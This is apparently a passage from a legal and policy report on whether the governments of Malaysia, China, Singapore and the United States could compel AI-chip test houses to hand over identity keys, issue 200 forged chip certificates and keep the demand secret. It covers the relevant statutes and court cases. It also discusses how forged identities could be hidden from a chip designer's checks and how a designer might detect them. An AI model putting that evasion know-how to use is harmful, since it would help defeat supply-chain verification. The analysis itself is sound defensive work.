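Section 17 of the Government of Malaysia's *National Security Council Act 2016* (2016) is the simplest of these to use. It lets a council of senior ministers and security chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, direct "any person" to hand over information related to national security, without a judge's approval or an emergency. A company could argue that Parliament meant the section to cover only public bodies, since its heading mentions nobody else. The section also sets no penalty for refusing. The keys of an American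 company's chips have little obvious connection with Malaysia's security, though the Council would make the initial decision on that.

Police powers are more forceful but require a suspected crime. Under the Government of Malaysia's *Criminal Procedure Code (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2012), officers looking for evidence of a security offence can break down doors and hold people on the premises until the search is over. They can search without a warrant if a delay would probably let somebody remove the evidence, according to the Norwegian telecoms group Telenor's *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017). Section 116B also entitles police to any passwords and decryption codes they need to understand computer data. That would cover an encrypted file of identity keys, but it would be less useful against a signing machine designed never to reveal its keys.

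The public prosecutor, rather than a judge, authorises interception. Global Network Initiative (2017) explains that the Government of Malaysia's *Security Offences (Special Measures) Act 2012* (2012) covers communications likely to contain information about a security offence, such as sabotage, terrorism or waging war against the king. In 2014 a minister listed four more statutes with interception powers, Malay Mail (2014) reported. One of these, section 116C of the Criminal Procedure Code, lets police enter premises and install a recording device, and Telenor notes that it does not specify whether they need a warrant. If traffic between machines counts as a communication, such a device could record secrets sent from an outside machine into the chips without the plant managers' help, unless that machine encrypted them.

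As in Taiwan, a wish to clone chips would not justify using these criminal powers. But the Security Offences Act also lets police hold a suspect for up to 28 days, and a manager might reasonably worry that officers would not test their suspicions carefully.

Malaysia's power to take over a plant is broader than its Chinese equivalent. Article 17 of China's Intelligence Law may not cover a designer's signing machine, whereas section 30 of Malaysia's National Security Council Act covers any "movable property". Officials can use what they take for any purpose they think expedient for national security, even if a law or contract restricts its use. They could therefore try to issue the 200 certificates themselves, though they would still have to get past the machine's checks. An owner has 14 days after the seizure to submit an objection to an advisory committee appointed by the Director General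 of National Security. The Director General also sets the compensation, and New Straits Times' *Acquiring private properties under NSC Act* (2016) pointed out that the Act gives no further detail on how.

However, section 30 applies only inside a security area. The prime minister can declare one for up to six months at a time when something threatens serious harm to the people, the economy or "any other interest of Malaysia". Human Rights Watch called for the Act's immediate repeal in *Malaysia New Law Gives Government Sweeping Powers* (2016), partly because a security area can include the whole country. But under the text gazetted in 2016, the prime minister must publish the declaration and lay it before Parliament, and the two houses can annul it. Because the declaration is published, a designer abroad would know that troops might be in the plant and could stop accepting its certificates.

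Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* took effect on 26 August 2024, according to NACSA, the national cyber security agency. Its main duties fall on organisations that run critical systems, which PwC's *Cyber Security Act 2024* summarises as those whose disruption would harm key national functions, public safety or public order. The law firm LHAG (2024) lists trade, industry and the economy among the sectors covered, so the authorities could conceivably designate a large test plant. As in Taiwan, an order to falsify a plant's records would conflict with the law's purpose.

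### An official order to forge, and to keep quiet

None of these statutes empowers officials to order a false product or certificate. Section 5 of the National Security Council Act has the widest wording, letting the Council do "all things necessary or expedient" for its functions, regardless of any other law. But the section's examples are about directing government bodies, and a power for the Council to act does not by itself oblige a company to act for it. Section 31 lets officials demand the use of "resources" in a security area, including utilities and assets, but an engineer's false statement is hard to describe as either.

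The Act protects officials from lawsuits and prosecution for what they do in good faith, but it does not give the same protection to a company that obeys them. A manager who certified 200 nonexistent chips would have to trust the public prosecutor, perhaps under a later government, not to bring charges.

Malaysian law supports secrecy much better. Under section 37, anyone who learns about the Council's affairs and discloses them without its permission faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to RM100,000, or both. The section has an exception for court proceedings but none for customers. The Official Secrets Act of 1972 is stricter, because an authorised official can classify a document as secret and the courts cannot review that decision. Anyone who then passes the document on without authority faces one to seven years in prison. If officials classified the test demand as secret, a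 manager who sent a copy to AMD would probably commit this offence.

On paper, the legal position resembles China's. Officials can get copies of any secrets the site holds and silence the people who know, but they have no clear power to order the forgery. The larger difference is in the courts. A Malaysian company can ask the High Court to quash an order without a legal basis, though the government would cite the protection for acts in good faith. Malaysian judges have also ruled against very powerful people. Najib Razak, who was prime minister when Parliament passed the National Security Council Act, went to prison for corruption in 2022, although he had lost office four years earlier. That case was public, so it is only modest evidence of how a company would fare against a secret demand.

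### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

Malaysia's own policy on AI chips gives its government a reason to want accurate records. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or tranship high-performance US-origin AI chips, according to Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments*. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the rule responds to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around American export controls. The rule is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all power over unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) accordingly describes the rule's purpose as restricting chips that may be used for such weapons.

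The trade ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. The rule covers chips that can perform at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, as well as some less powerful ones. The exporter must send the ministry a form at least 30 days before shipment, including for goods that pass through free industrial zones. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and an individual up to ten years in prison.

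The form requires the chips' models, manufacturer, quantity and final user, but not their serial numbers or public keys. An inspector could check that a lot contained 10,000 chips and still not know that the plant had issued 10,200 identities. The controlled goods are chips and computers, so someone could also send a file of identity keys abroad without filling in the form. The rule makes it riskier to smuggle chips through Malaysia, which could make forged identities more useful to smugglers, who would want missing chips to appear to be where the paperwork lists them.

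### How far Chinese law reaches

China's Intelligence Law does not state whether the duty to assist intelligence work applies outside China. Mannheimer Swartling concludes, for three independent reasons, that the duty could apply to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries.

China's Intelligence Law could affect a Chinese-owned plant in Penang in three ways. First, it may apply to the plant directly. China's Cybersecurity Law applies expressly within Chinese territory, but the Intelligence Law has no such limit, and international law sometimes lets a country regulate the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered there. Second, Chinese citizens have a duty to cooperate wherever they live, which would cover any who work at the plant. Third, intelligence officials could ask the parent company to use its powers as a shareholder to instruct the subsidiary, or to replace its managers with Chinese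 citizens who would have that duty.

The argument from the wording is the weakest, since it relies on what the law does not say. To show that "organization" can mean a whole group, the firm cites a Chinese regulation that treats a foreign organisation as including its branches in China. But a branch is legally part of the company that opens it, while TF AMD is a separate Malaysian company. The firm did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese court would, and it says its literal reading is not a formal legal opinion. The argument about shareholder powers depends much less on the wording, because Tongfu's headquarters are in Nantong, where Chinese law certainly applies.

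Beijing's public position is that companies must follow the law of the country where they operate. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations and citizens have to assist intelligence work, but told reporters that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad, according to Yang. Zhong Lun goes further, arguing that the duty to assist does not cover Huawei's staff and subsidiaries abroad. A company could not rely on Zhang's statement in court, and the statement does not help where local law permits what an agency wants. Still, a Tongfu executive could quote it when asking officials to drop a request that would break Malaysian law.

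Paul Haswell, the Hong Kong lawyer, dismissed the territorial question as "a red herring", since the state can punish a refusal anyway. His argument is persuasive for Tongfu, which has its headquarters and most of its plants in China, but less so for a Malaysian engineer with no family or property there.

### An order that arrives through head office

If Chinese intelligence officials gave Tongfu in Nantong the test demand for a batch of chips in Penang, its executives, like the manager in Suzhou, would have a weak legal argument against forging the identities and strong reasons not to tell anyone. They would then have to get people in Malaysia to do the work.

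Tongfu's 85 per cent stake presumably lets it choose most of the local directors. But under Malaysia's Companies Act 2016, a director appointed by a shareholder must put the company's interests above that shareholder's wishes. It would be hard to argue that deceiving the plant's main customer was good for the company. A director who breaches the duty to act in good faith and in the company's best interest faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to RM3 million.

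Any offence by the plant manager would depend on what head office asked for. Handing over copies of keys would break the plant's promises of confidentiality, which is mainly a matter for a civil court. It might also be a crime under the Computer Crimes Act 1997, which the government has proposed replacing. The Act makes it an offence to pass on a code or "other means of access to a computer" without authority. An identity key proves which chip is responding, so a court might not regard it as a means of access.

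Creating the 200 identities is more clearly criminal. If the manager misused a designer's signing machine, the certificates would appear to come from a company that had never approved them. That is close to the ordinary definition of forgery, which carries up to seven years in prison under Malaysia's Penal Code when its purpose is to cheat. If a separate facility signed the certificates, the plant would have to add false entries to its own list of chips. That list would probably not be a forgery in law, because it really would come from the plant. Prosecutors would be more likely to charge the manager with cheating, which carries up to ten years, or with falsifying the employer's records, which carries up to seven. They would have to prove dishonesty or an intent to defraud, but the purpose of the extra identities would be good evidence of both.

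An order from Beijing would not be a defence. For a crime like this, the Penal Code excuses a person who acts under threats only if they reasonably fear instant death, so fear of losing a job or a promotion would not be enough.

Secrecy would be the hardest part of the demand to enforce in Penang. A Malaysian engineer owes no duty under Chinese law and could report the matter to the police. Malaysia's whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, but not an engineer who goes straight to AMD. Malaysian officials could then act against the scheme, for instance by ordering the plant to hand over its correspondence with Nantong. Chinese nationals at the plant would be in a much worse position, because Chinese law forbids them to disclose what they know and they may have relatives within reach of the Chinese authorities.

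### Pressure that avoids Malaysian law

The easiest target for Chinese officials would be data that has already left Malaysia, because they could get it without anyone committing a crime there. Tongfu reports that its Suzhou and Penang plants worked more closely together in 2025 and introduced more digital systems, but does not describe what data they share. If Penang's test records, or any keys among them, reached a server in Nantong, officials could demand them there under the Data Security Law. Nobody in Penang would have to know about the demand, and Malaysian courts would have no case to decide.

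A parent company can also influence a plant through staffing, by sending its own engineers abroad, appointing a new head of information technology, or promoting a cooperative manager. Each decision looks like normal business, so neither AMD nor the Malaysian authorities would have an obvious reason to object. American export rules depend partly on where a test house's parent has its headquarters.

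The Chinese state has some financial influence over Tongfu, but AMD has more. Tongfu, one of China's 500 largest private manufacturers, received several hundred million yuan in new grants and subsidies from government projects and other schemes in 2025. That year, 14.6 billion yuan of its revenue, or 52 per cent, came from one unnamed customer. The customer is almost certainly AMD, since Tongfu says it packages and tests more than 80 per cent of AMD's relevant products. If AMD discovered forged identities and left, Tongfu would lose far more than the grants are worth. A government that believed national security was at stake might accept that loss, but Tongfu's executives would have strong reason to argue against an order to forge identities.

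AMD could not leave quickly either. AMD (2026) reported buying US$1.2 billion of services, mostly packaging and testing, from its part-owned suppliers in the first half of 2026. AMD would need time to find that much capacity elsewhere, and in the meantime might have to keep using a plant it no longer trusted.

If AMD and Tongfu fell out over the Penang plant, AMD could, as a minority shareholder, ask a Malaysian court to stop Tongfu from running the joint venture unfairly. The court could enforce its orders against the people who operate the machines. Nexperia had no such remedy in Dongguan, because the Amsterdam court could not enforce its orders against the managers there. If the dispute were over the Suzhou plant, which has the same two owners, AMD would have to go to a Chinese court.

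## Singaporean powers over companies and computer systems

Singapore's ministers can give companies orders that officials in Taiwan and Malaysia have no clear power to give. One law lets a minister direct any organisation to act against a threat to computers. An organisation that obeys in good faith is immune from lawsuits and prosecution, while refusal can lead to prison. Another law lets ministers order certain companies to do almost anything the ministers consider necessary for national security. A government could cite either law to support the test demand, but it would have to stretch the meaning of the first, and the second does not yet cover any chip company.

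### What Singapore makes and tests

Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips by the government's estimate, but not the main processors for leading AI accelerators. VSMC, a joint venture of the Dutch chipmaker NXP and the TSMC-backed foundry Vanguard, opened a US$7.8 billion wafer plant there in September 2026 (Oh, 2026, *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore*). The Taiwanese foundry UMC unveiled an expansion in 2025 (Lim, 2026, *Chip players in Singapore ride AI wave to bump up investments*). Both companies use older processes than AI accelerators need, so packaging and testing in Singapore matter more for chip identities than wafer-making does. King Yuan's new test plant is also there.

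STATS ChipPAC, a large test house based in Singapore, was still a subsidiary of China's JCET in August 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *STATS ChipPAC readies broad packaging price hikes on AI-driven OSAT squeeze* (2026). China Resources, a Chinese state-owned group, took control of JCET in 2024, so Beijing could pressure JCET, as it could pressure Tongfu over the plant in Penang. There seems to be no public account of which Singapore plants, if any, give AI chips their identities.

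### Directions against a computer threat

The broadest power over computers is section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act 2018, which LawPlayer's *Emergency cybersecurity measures and requirements* reproduces in full. It lets a minister sign a certificate, without a judge's approval, directing any person or organisation to take the measures needed against a threat to a computer. The minister must be satisfied that this is necessary to prevent, detect or counter a "serious and imminent threat" to an essential service or to Singapore's security, economy, foreign relations or other listed interests.

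Parliament gave ministers a similar power in 2013. The law firm Pinsent Masons said at the time that the wording gave the minister wide scope over what to order. Amendments to the 2018 Act that took effect on 31 October 2025 created new categories of regulated companies and systems, but a test house can fall under section 23 whether or not it belongs to one of them.

The section's examples of possible measures include supplying information about the design, configuration or operation of any computer. An AI chip probably counts as a computer, because Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) defines one as a data processing device that performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions. A minister who feared that counterfeit chips had entered government data centres could therefore plausibly demand a test house's file of identity keys.

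The 200 extra identities are harder to justify. The section does not mention false certificates, but it lists its examples "without limitation", so they are not exhaustive. Security engineers often use decoy machines to attract hackers and study their methods, and a decoy would be more convincing if its chips seemed genuine. During a serious attack on AI data centres, a minister could direct a test house to issue identities for decoys and call this a measure to detect the threat. The company's lawyers would ask why the government couldn't use 200 genuine chips, since the section covers only necessary measures, but a court might still accept the minister's answer.

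The other motives for forging identities do not fit the section well. Helping somebody hide smuggled chips does not protect any computer. Forging an identity to read a cloud customer's data would undermine the cybersecurity that the Act is meant to protect, which it defines to include keeping information confidential and intact. A minister might be able to justify reading one suspected hacker's data by arguing that it would help stop an attack on other machines, but that argument could hardly justify a general stock of false identities.

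Section 20, which LawPlayer also reproduces, lets the Commissioner of Cybersecurity direct people to carry out remedial measures during an investigation of a serious threat or incident. Issuing a false certificate would be hard to classify as a remedial measure.

### Immunity and the penalty for refusal

A direction under section 23 overrides contracts and other laws, except the protection for confidential communications with lawyers. The company has no civil or criminal liability for what it does in good faith to comply, and neither does anyone who follows the company's instructions for that purpose. A manager in Singapore who issued 200 false certificates under a valid direction would therefore not risk the criminal charges that a manager in Penang would.

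The immunity would also prevent the designer from winning damages in Singapore for breach of confidentiality if a test house handed over identity keys under a valid direction. The designer could still stop using the test house, and it might be able to sue elsewhere, because a Singaporean statute does not bind an American court.

The immunity depends on "good faith", so a manager who knew that the supposed threat was an excuse would have trouble relying on it. But few managers would be able to tell. The minister could say that the evidence was secret, and a manager who couldn't check might honestly believe the threat was real.

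Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries a fine of up to S$50,000 (about US$39,000), up to ten years in prison, or both. On paper, this is far harsher than the 15 days' detention for obstruction under China's Intelligence Law. The test house could argue that an unlawful direction gave it a reasonable excuse, but it would risk these penalties if it was wrong.

Section 23 also bars officials from using or disclosing the information without the owner's permission, except to counter a computer threat, to report an offence, or when a court or another law requires it. Breaking this rule carries up to 12 months in prison, and the Act gives public officers no immunity from prosecution. An official who used a test house's keys to make clones for smugglers would be committing an offence, although the government's own prosecutor would have to bring the case.

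### Police access to computers

The police have a more ordinary way to obtain a test house's keys. LawPlayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 39* (2010) lets them search a computer and copy its data if they reasonably suspect that it contains evidence of an arrestable offence. Singapore Statutes Online's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010* (2010) defines an arrestable offence as one for which police may ordinarily arrest someone without a warrant. As in Taiwan and Malaysia, officers would need a real investigation before they could copy a file of keys.

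Section 39 covers computers "whether in Singapore or elsewhere", if the police work in or from Singapore. If a terminal at the plant gave access to the designer's certificate facility abroad, officers might try to search that facility too. The power covers only inspecting and copying, so they could not use it to make the facility sign anything.

Section 40, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Power to access decryption information*, lets the Public Prosecutor authorise officers to obtain the means of decrypting data. Officers could use this power to open an encrypted file of identity keys. It is less clear whether an identity key itself counts as decryption information, because a chip uses it to sign messages rather than decrypt them.

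A minister can also give some of these powers under sections 39 and 40 to a named person or organisation by issuing a certificate under section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act. For example, a minister could authorise a security contractor to search a test house's computers. If the test house obstructed the contractor without a reasonable excuse, it would commit an offence with the same maximum penalty as refusing a direction given to the test house itself.

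### Orders to companies designated for national security

The Significant Investments Review Act took effect on 28 March 2024. Its main purpose is to control who owns companies that matter to Singapore's security, but it also gives the government broader power to order a company to act than any other law discussed so far. Section 30 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Significant Investments Review Act 2024* (2024) lets a minister require a designated company "to do or not do any act or thing" in relation to its business. The minister only has to consider the order necessary and in the interest of national security, or of the security and reliability of the company's business.

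Issuing certificates is part of a test house's business, so those words could cover the 200 identities without any explanation involving decoys. But section 30 does not override other laws or give the company immunity, and the company could argue that a power to order "any act" does not include ordering a fraud. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is higher, and further fines for each day the offence continues. Section 29 lets the minister appoint somebody to run the company, which might be easier than persuading its managers to comply.

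The minister must first designate the company and publish the designation in the official gazette as soon as practicable. No chip maker or test house appears in the published designations. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) counts nine designated companies, mostly in defence, logistics and petrochemicals. The Government Gazette's *Designation of Designated Entity* (2026) added an energy company and a port company on 30 July 2026. According to Dechert, the minister considers whether a company has a critical function with few or no alternatives. But most test houses have competitors. If a test house were designated, a chip designer that saw the listing would know that the government had acquired new powers over the test house.

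Section 32 can affect companies that are not on the list, but only after a change of ownership or control. If the company acts against national security within two years of the change, the minister can publish a notice of review and then issue directions, including a ban on disclosing information about the company's affairs. The minister can also make "any other direction" considered appropriate, and these directions override other written laws. The section's other examples mostly concern shares and control, so the section would be a strange basis for an order to forge certificates. JCET bought STATS ChipPAC in 2015, long before the Act existed, so that purchase could not trigger a review now.

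### Detention and official secrets

The Law Revision Commission's *Internal Security Act* (1960) gives officials more power over people than over companies. Under section 8, the government can detain a person for up to two years, or restrict their activities and employment, to prevent harm to Singapore's security. It cannot use this section to order a test house to produce anything. A manager might fear detention for refusing an order that officials called urgent, but in recent years the government has used the Act mainly against suspected terrorists.

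The government would probably rely on the Official Secrets Act to keep the test demand secret. The Act forbids people to pass on information that an official has given them in confidence, on pain of up to two years in prison. It also covers non-military information. In 1994 a court fined five people, including a newspaper editor, over the publication of an unreleased estimate of economic growth. If officials made the test demand in confidence, an engineer who warned the designer could well be breaking this law.

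Section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act does not forbid a company to tell its customers that it has received a direction. According to CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights, Singapore's telecoms law gives the minister a similar power over telecoms operators and lets the minister keep directions confidential. A test house could argue that Parliament would have included a confidentiality rule in section 23 if it had wanted one, but this would be little help against a charge under the Official Secrets Act.

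| Law | Copies of secrets | 200 extra identities | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, section 23 | Yes, to counter a serious threat | Arguable for decoys, weak for other purposes | No ban on telling customers about the direction |
| Criminal Procedure Code, sections 39 and 40 | Yes, in a criminal investigation | No | No general ban in these sections |
| Significant Investments Review Act, section 30 | Yes, from a designated company | Arguable, but without immunity | The order can stay unpublished; the designation cannot |
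| Internal Security Act, section 8 | No | No | Detention or restrictions on individuals |
| Official Secrets Act | No | No | Yes, if officials make the demand in confidence |

### How far the courts can look

Singapore's judges once claimed a broad power to review security decisions. In *Chng Suan Tze v Minister of Home Affairs* (1988), a case about detention under the Internal Security Act, the Singapore Court of Appeal held that "all power has legal limits" and that judges should be able to examine how officials use their discretion. Parliament responded by restricting judges to procedural questions in such cases, as *Singapore Comparative Law Review 2019* (2019) recounts. The court accepted the change in *Teo Soh Lung v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (1990).

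The restriction applies only to the Internal Security Act. Section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act has no equivalent, so a test house could ask the High Court to decide whether forging certificates counts as a measure against a computer threat. That is a question of law, which judges can answer without questioning the intelligence the minister relied on. They would probably be much more reluctant to decide whether the threat was serious.

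In 2015 the Court of Appeal used this kind of review to free Tan Seet Eng, an alleged football match-fixer whom the government had detained under a different law, because the stated grounds did not show that he threatened public safety in Singapore. Police arrested him again within a week, and in 2018 Parliament amended that law to make the minister's decisions final. A company might therefore defeat an improper direction but soon face a new one or a new statute.

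The Significant Investments Review Act restricts court challenges even more. Section 46 lets the courts review only the procedure behind a minister's decision, even if the minister exceeded the power. The company can ask the minister to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal of three Singaporeans, led by a Supreme Court judge. It must obey in the meantime, so the 200 certificates could already be in use by the time the tribunal cancelled an order to forge identities.

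### Reputation as a restraint

A government with such broad powers could probably compel a test house more easily than Taiwan or Malaysia could. The best reason to doubt that it would is the risk of losing foreign business. Singapore has little land and almost no natural resources, and it attracts foreign companies partly by promising that contracts and property are safe there. If designers learned that a test house had forged identities on a minister's orders, they could send their chips to Malaysia or Taiwan, and banks and drug companies might wonder what else the government had ordered.

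Members of Parliament raised this concern when they debated the Significant Investments Review Act. They complained that the bill did not clearly define national security and worried that it would discourage foreign investment, but Parliament passed it, according to VCCI's *Singapore passes law to manage significant investments into critical entities*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Significant Investments Review Act 2024* notes that no Singaporean law has defined "national security interests". The short list of designated companies suggests that ministers have been careful with the power so far, though two years is not a long record.

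The prosecutions over servers with AI chips are more direct evidence of what the government wants to protect. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026, and the police said they would safeguard Singapore's "integrity as a trusted global financial and business hub".

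In November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Those charges involve 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the server makers of wrongdoing.

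The alleged crime is a false statement to a supplier about who would use the hardware. A test house that reported 200 nonexistent chips to a designer would be making a similar false statement, and a government that had ordered it would look hypocritical if the order became public. Singapore also has a lot of chip business to lose. Tan notes that Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its sales in one quarter to Singapore, while products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Most of this trade consists of contracts and invoices, which companies could move much faster than a factory.

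However, the prosecutions show only how Singapore treated private fraud while American officials were asking whether smugglers had used the country to supply China, and ministers might act differently in a security crisis of their own. Concern for its reputation would also restrain the government only if it expected people to find out about a secret order, and the Official Secrets Act makes it more likely that the order would stay secret.

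A designer can strengthen the restraint by making a forgery harder to hide. It can compare the foundry's count of good chips sent to the Singapore plant with the number of certificates the plant requests. Singapore's government cannot order the foundry to falsify its count, because the wafers for leading AI chips are made elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan. The plant could still assign the 200 identities to chips that failed the final test, so the designer would also need to get the rejects back and count them.

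## The United States as a host government

In the best-known attempt to make a company sign something against its will, an American court ordered Apple in 2016 to write and sign special software for an iPhone. Apple never complied. None of the US government's main powers over companies mentions false certificates, and companies can fight such orders before independent judges, sometimes in public. But American surveillance law also imposes broad duties to assist the government, which a secret court enforces. The US government has less need to use a test house than other host governments do, because the companies that certify most of the world's leading AI chips are American.

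### What American plants do

TSMC's first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. Amkor broke ground on a packaging and test campus near Phoenix that same month but did not expect to start production until early 2028, so most AI wafers from Arizona probably still went to Taiwan for packaging in late 2026. Intel makes processors in Arizona and Oregon and does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but much of its final assembly and testing takes place abroad. Few AI accelerators are therefore likely to get their identities in the United States.

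Chip designers matter more than factories in the United States. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and anyone who checks an Nvidia chip ultimately relies on Nvidia's root certificate. A government that could make Nvidia sign a false certificate would not need a plant in Arizona to help with the forgery, and would have to deceive only the customers.

The US government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025, without a board seat. That is a larger share than Taiwan's government holds in TSMC.

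### The All Writs Act and the order to Apple

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with established law. Judges use it to fill gaps, for example when a search warrant would be useless unless somebody helped to carry it out.

The Supreme Court explained how far such orders can go in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones, but the telephone company refused to lend it the lines it needed. The justices ruled five to four that the company had to help. They reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter because the suspects were using its network. They considered the burden light because the company was a regulated utility that used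 such recording devices itself and would be paid. They also found that the FBI had no other practical way to record the numbers. The court added that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

On 16 February 2016, Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, a married couple who had killed 14 people. The FBI had the phone but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple was to supply signed software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. The FBI could not write its own because an iPhone runs system software only if it carries Apple's signature. The software was to contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would work on no other device.

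In the terms used for the test demand, the order to Apple was an order to change the product, and it also compelled a signature. It wasn't quite an order to make a false statement, because the phone uses Apple's signature to verify that software comes from Apple, and this software would have. A certificate for a chip that does not exist would be false from the start.

Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to do the work, and warned that police everywhere would ask for the same thing. It also argued that Congress had considered giving the government such powers but had not done so. The government answered that it wanted help with one phone, whose owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search.

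On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, ruled for Apple in a separate drug case, even though the government wanted less from Apple there. The phone ran older software that Apple could bypass without writing anything new, as it had done for investigators about 70 times before. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act does not let courts give the government a power that Congress has considered and withheld, and that the request would fail the New York Telephone test in any case.

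No higher court settled the disagreement. On 28 March the government withdrew from the California case because an outside party had got into the phone, and in April it dropped the Brooklyn case after someone supplied the passcode. Neither magistrate's ruling binds other judges, so a company that received a similar order today could cite one and the government could cite the other.

An order for 200 extra identities would be harder to defend than the order to Apple. An intelligence agency that only wanted a stock of false identities would have no court case for the order to support. The FBI might have one if it were investigating a smuggler and wanted the identities for a sting. But the test house could reply that it had no part in the smuggling and that deceiving its main customer could ruin its business. Genuine chips might also work just as well in the sting, as with the decoys in Singapore.

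### Compelled signatures as speech

Apple also relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. American courts have treated computer code as speech, at least in part, and Apple objected to writing code that expressed a view it rejected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, focused its brief on the signature, arguing that Apple vouches for software by signing it and that an order to sign would therefore force Apple to vouch for the software. The Justice Department replied that the software was a tool rather than a message and that nobody outside Apple would ever read it.

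The department's reply has some force, since a phone is not an audience in the usual sense, but it is weaker when applied to a forged chip identity. Machines check certificates too, but a certificate contains a specific factual claim, and the customer or regulator who runs the check relies on the result. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A statement that both the government and the business know to be false could hardly qualify. The EFF has studied whether a court could make a company keep announcing that it had received no secret orders after it had received one. It found no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech, though its search would have missed any secret ruling.

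A foreign designer would have to rely on its American test house to make this argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

### Lavabit's encryption key

The government can get existing secrets much more easily, as the 2013 case of Lavabit, a small email company in Texas, shows. The FBI wanted to trace the messages of one Lavabit customer, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the FBI demanded the private key, which protected all of the company's roughly 400,000 users.

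A website's private key serves much the same purpose as a chip's identity key. The site uses the key to prove to a visitor's browser that it is genuine, and anyone with a copy can impersonate the site. The government promised to collect only the target's data, but the key itself did not limit collection to that data.

Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, first handed over the key as 11 printed pages in type too small to read. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until Levison supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days before closing the company. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the law allowed the government to demand the key, because Lavabit had not raised that argument properly in the lower court. The case leaves that question open, but a judge did order the disclosure, so a test house that kept a file of identity keys would be unwise to rely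 on the legal uncertainty for protection.

Levison could not tell his customers why he had closed Lavabit, and the court papers stayed sealed until October. Once they were public, GoDaddy revoked the certificate it had issued to Lavabit, because somebody else had the key.

### Section 702 and the duty to assist

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the closest American counterpart to the duty to assist under China's Intelligence Law. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of American service providers. A provider that receives a directive must supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and keep the collection secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves the rules for a year at a time, and officials then choose the targets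 without a separate order for each. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

FISA Section 702 used to bind mainly telecoms, email and cloud companies. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists four exceptions: places of public accommodation such as hotels, dwellings, community facilities and food service establishments. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) criticised the change for reaching "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. A chip test house sells a service, has computers that store messages and fits none of the four exceptions, so the law, read literally,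 could cover it. The Justice Department told senators in 2024 that it would use the new wording only against the type of company involved in an earlier court dispute, reportedly a data centre operator. A later administration could abandon that policy.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. The court reportedly approved the latest annual certification in March 2026, so by the Brennan Center's calculation collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, and by 18 November legislators had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill. One pending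 bill would narrow the definition of a provider again. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

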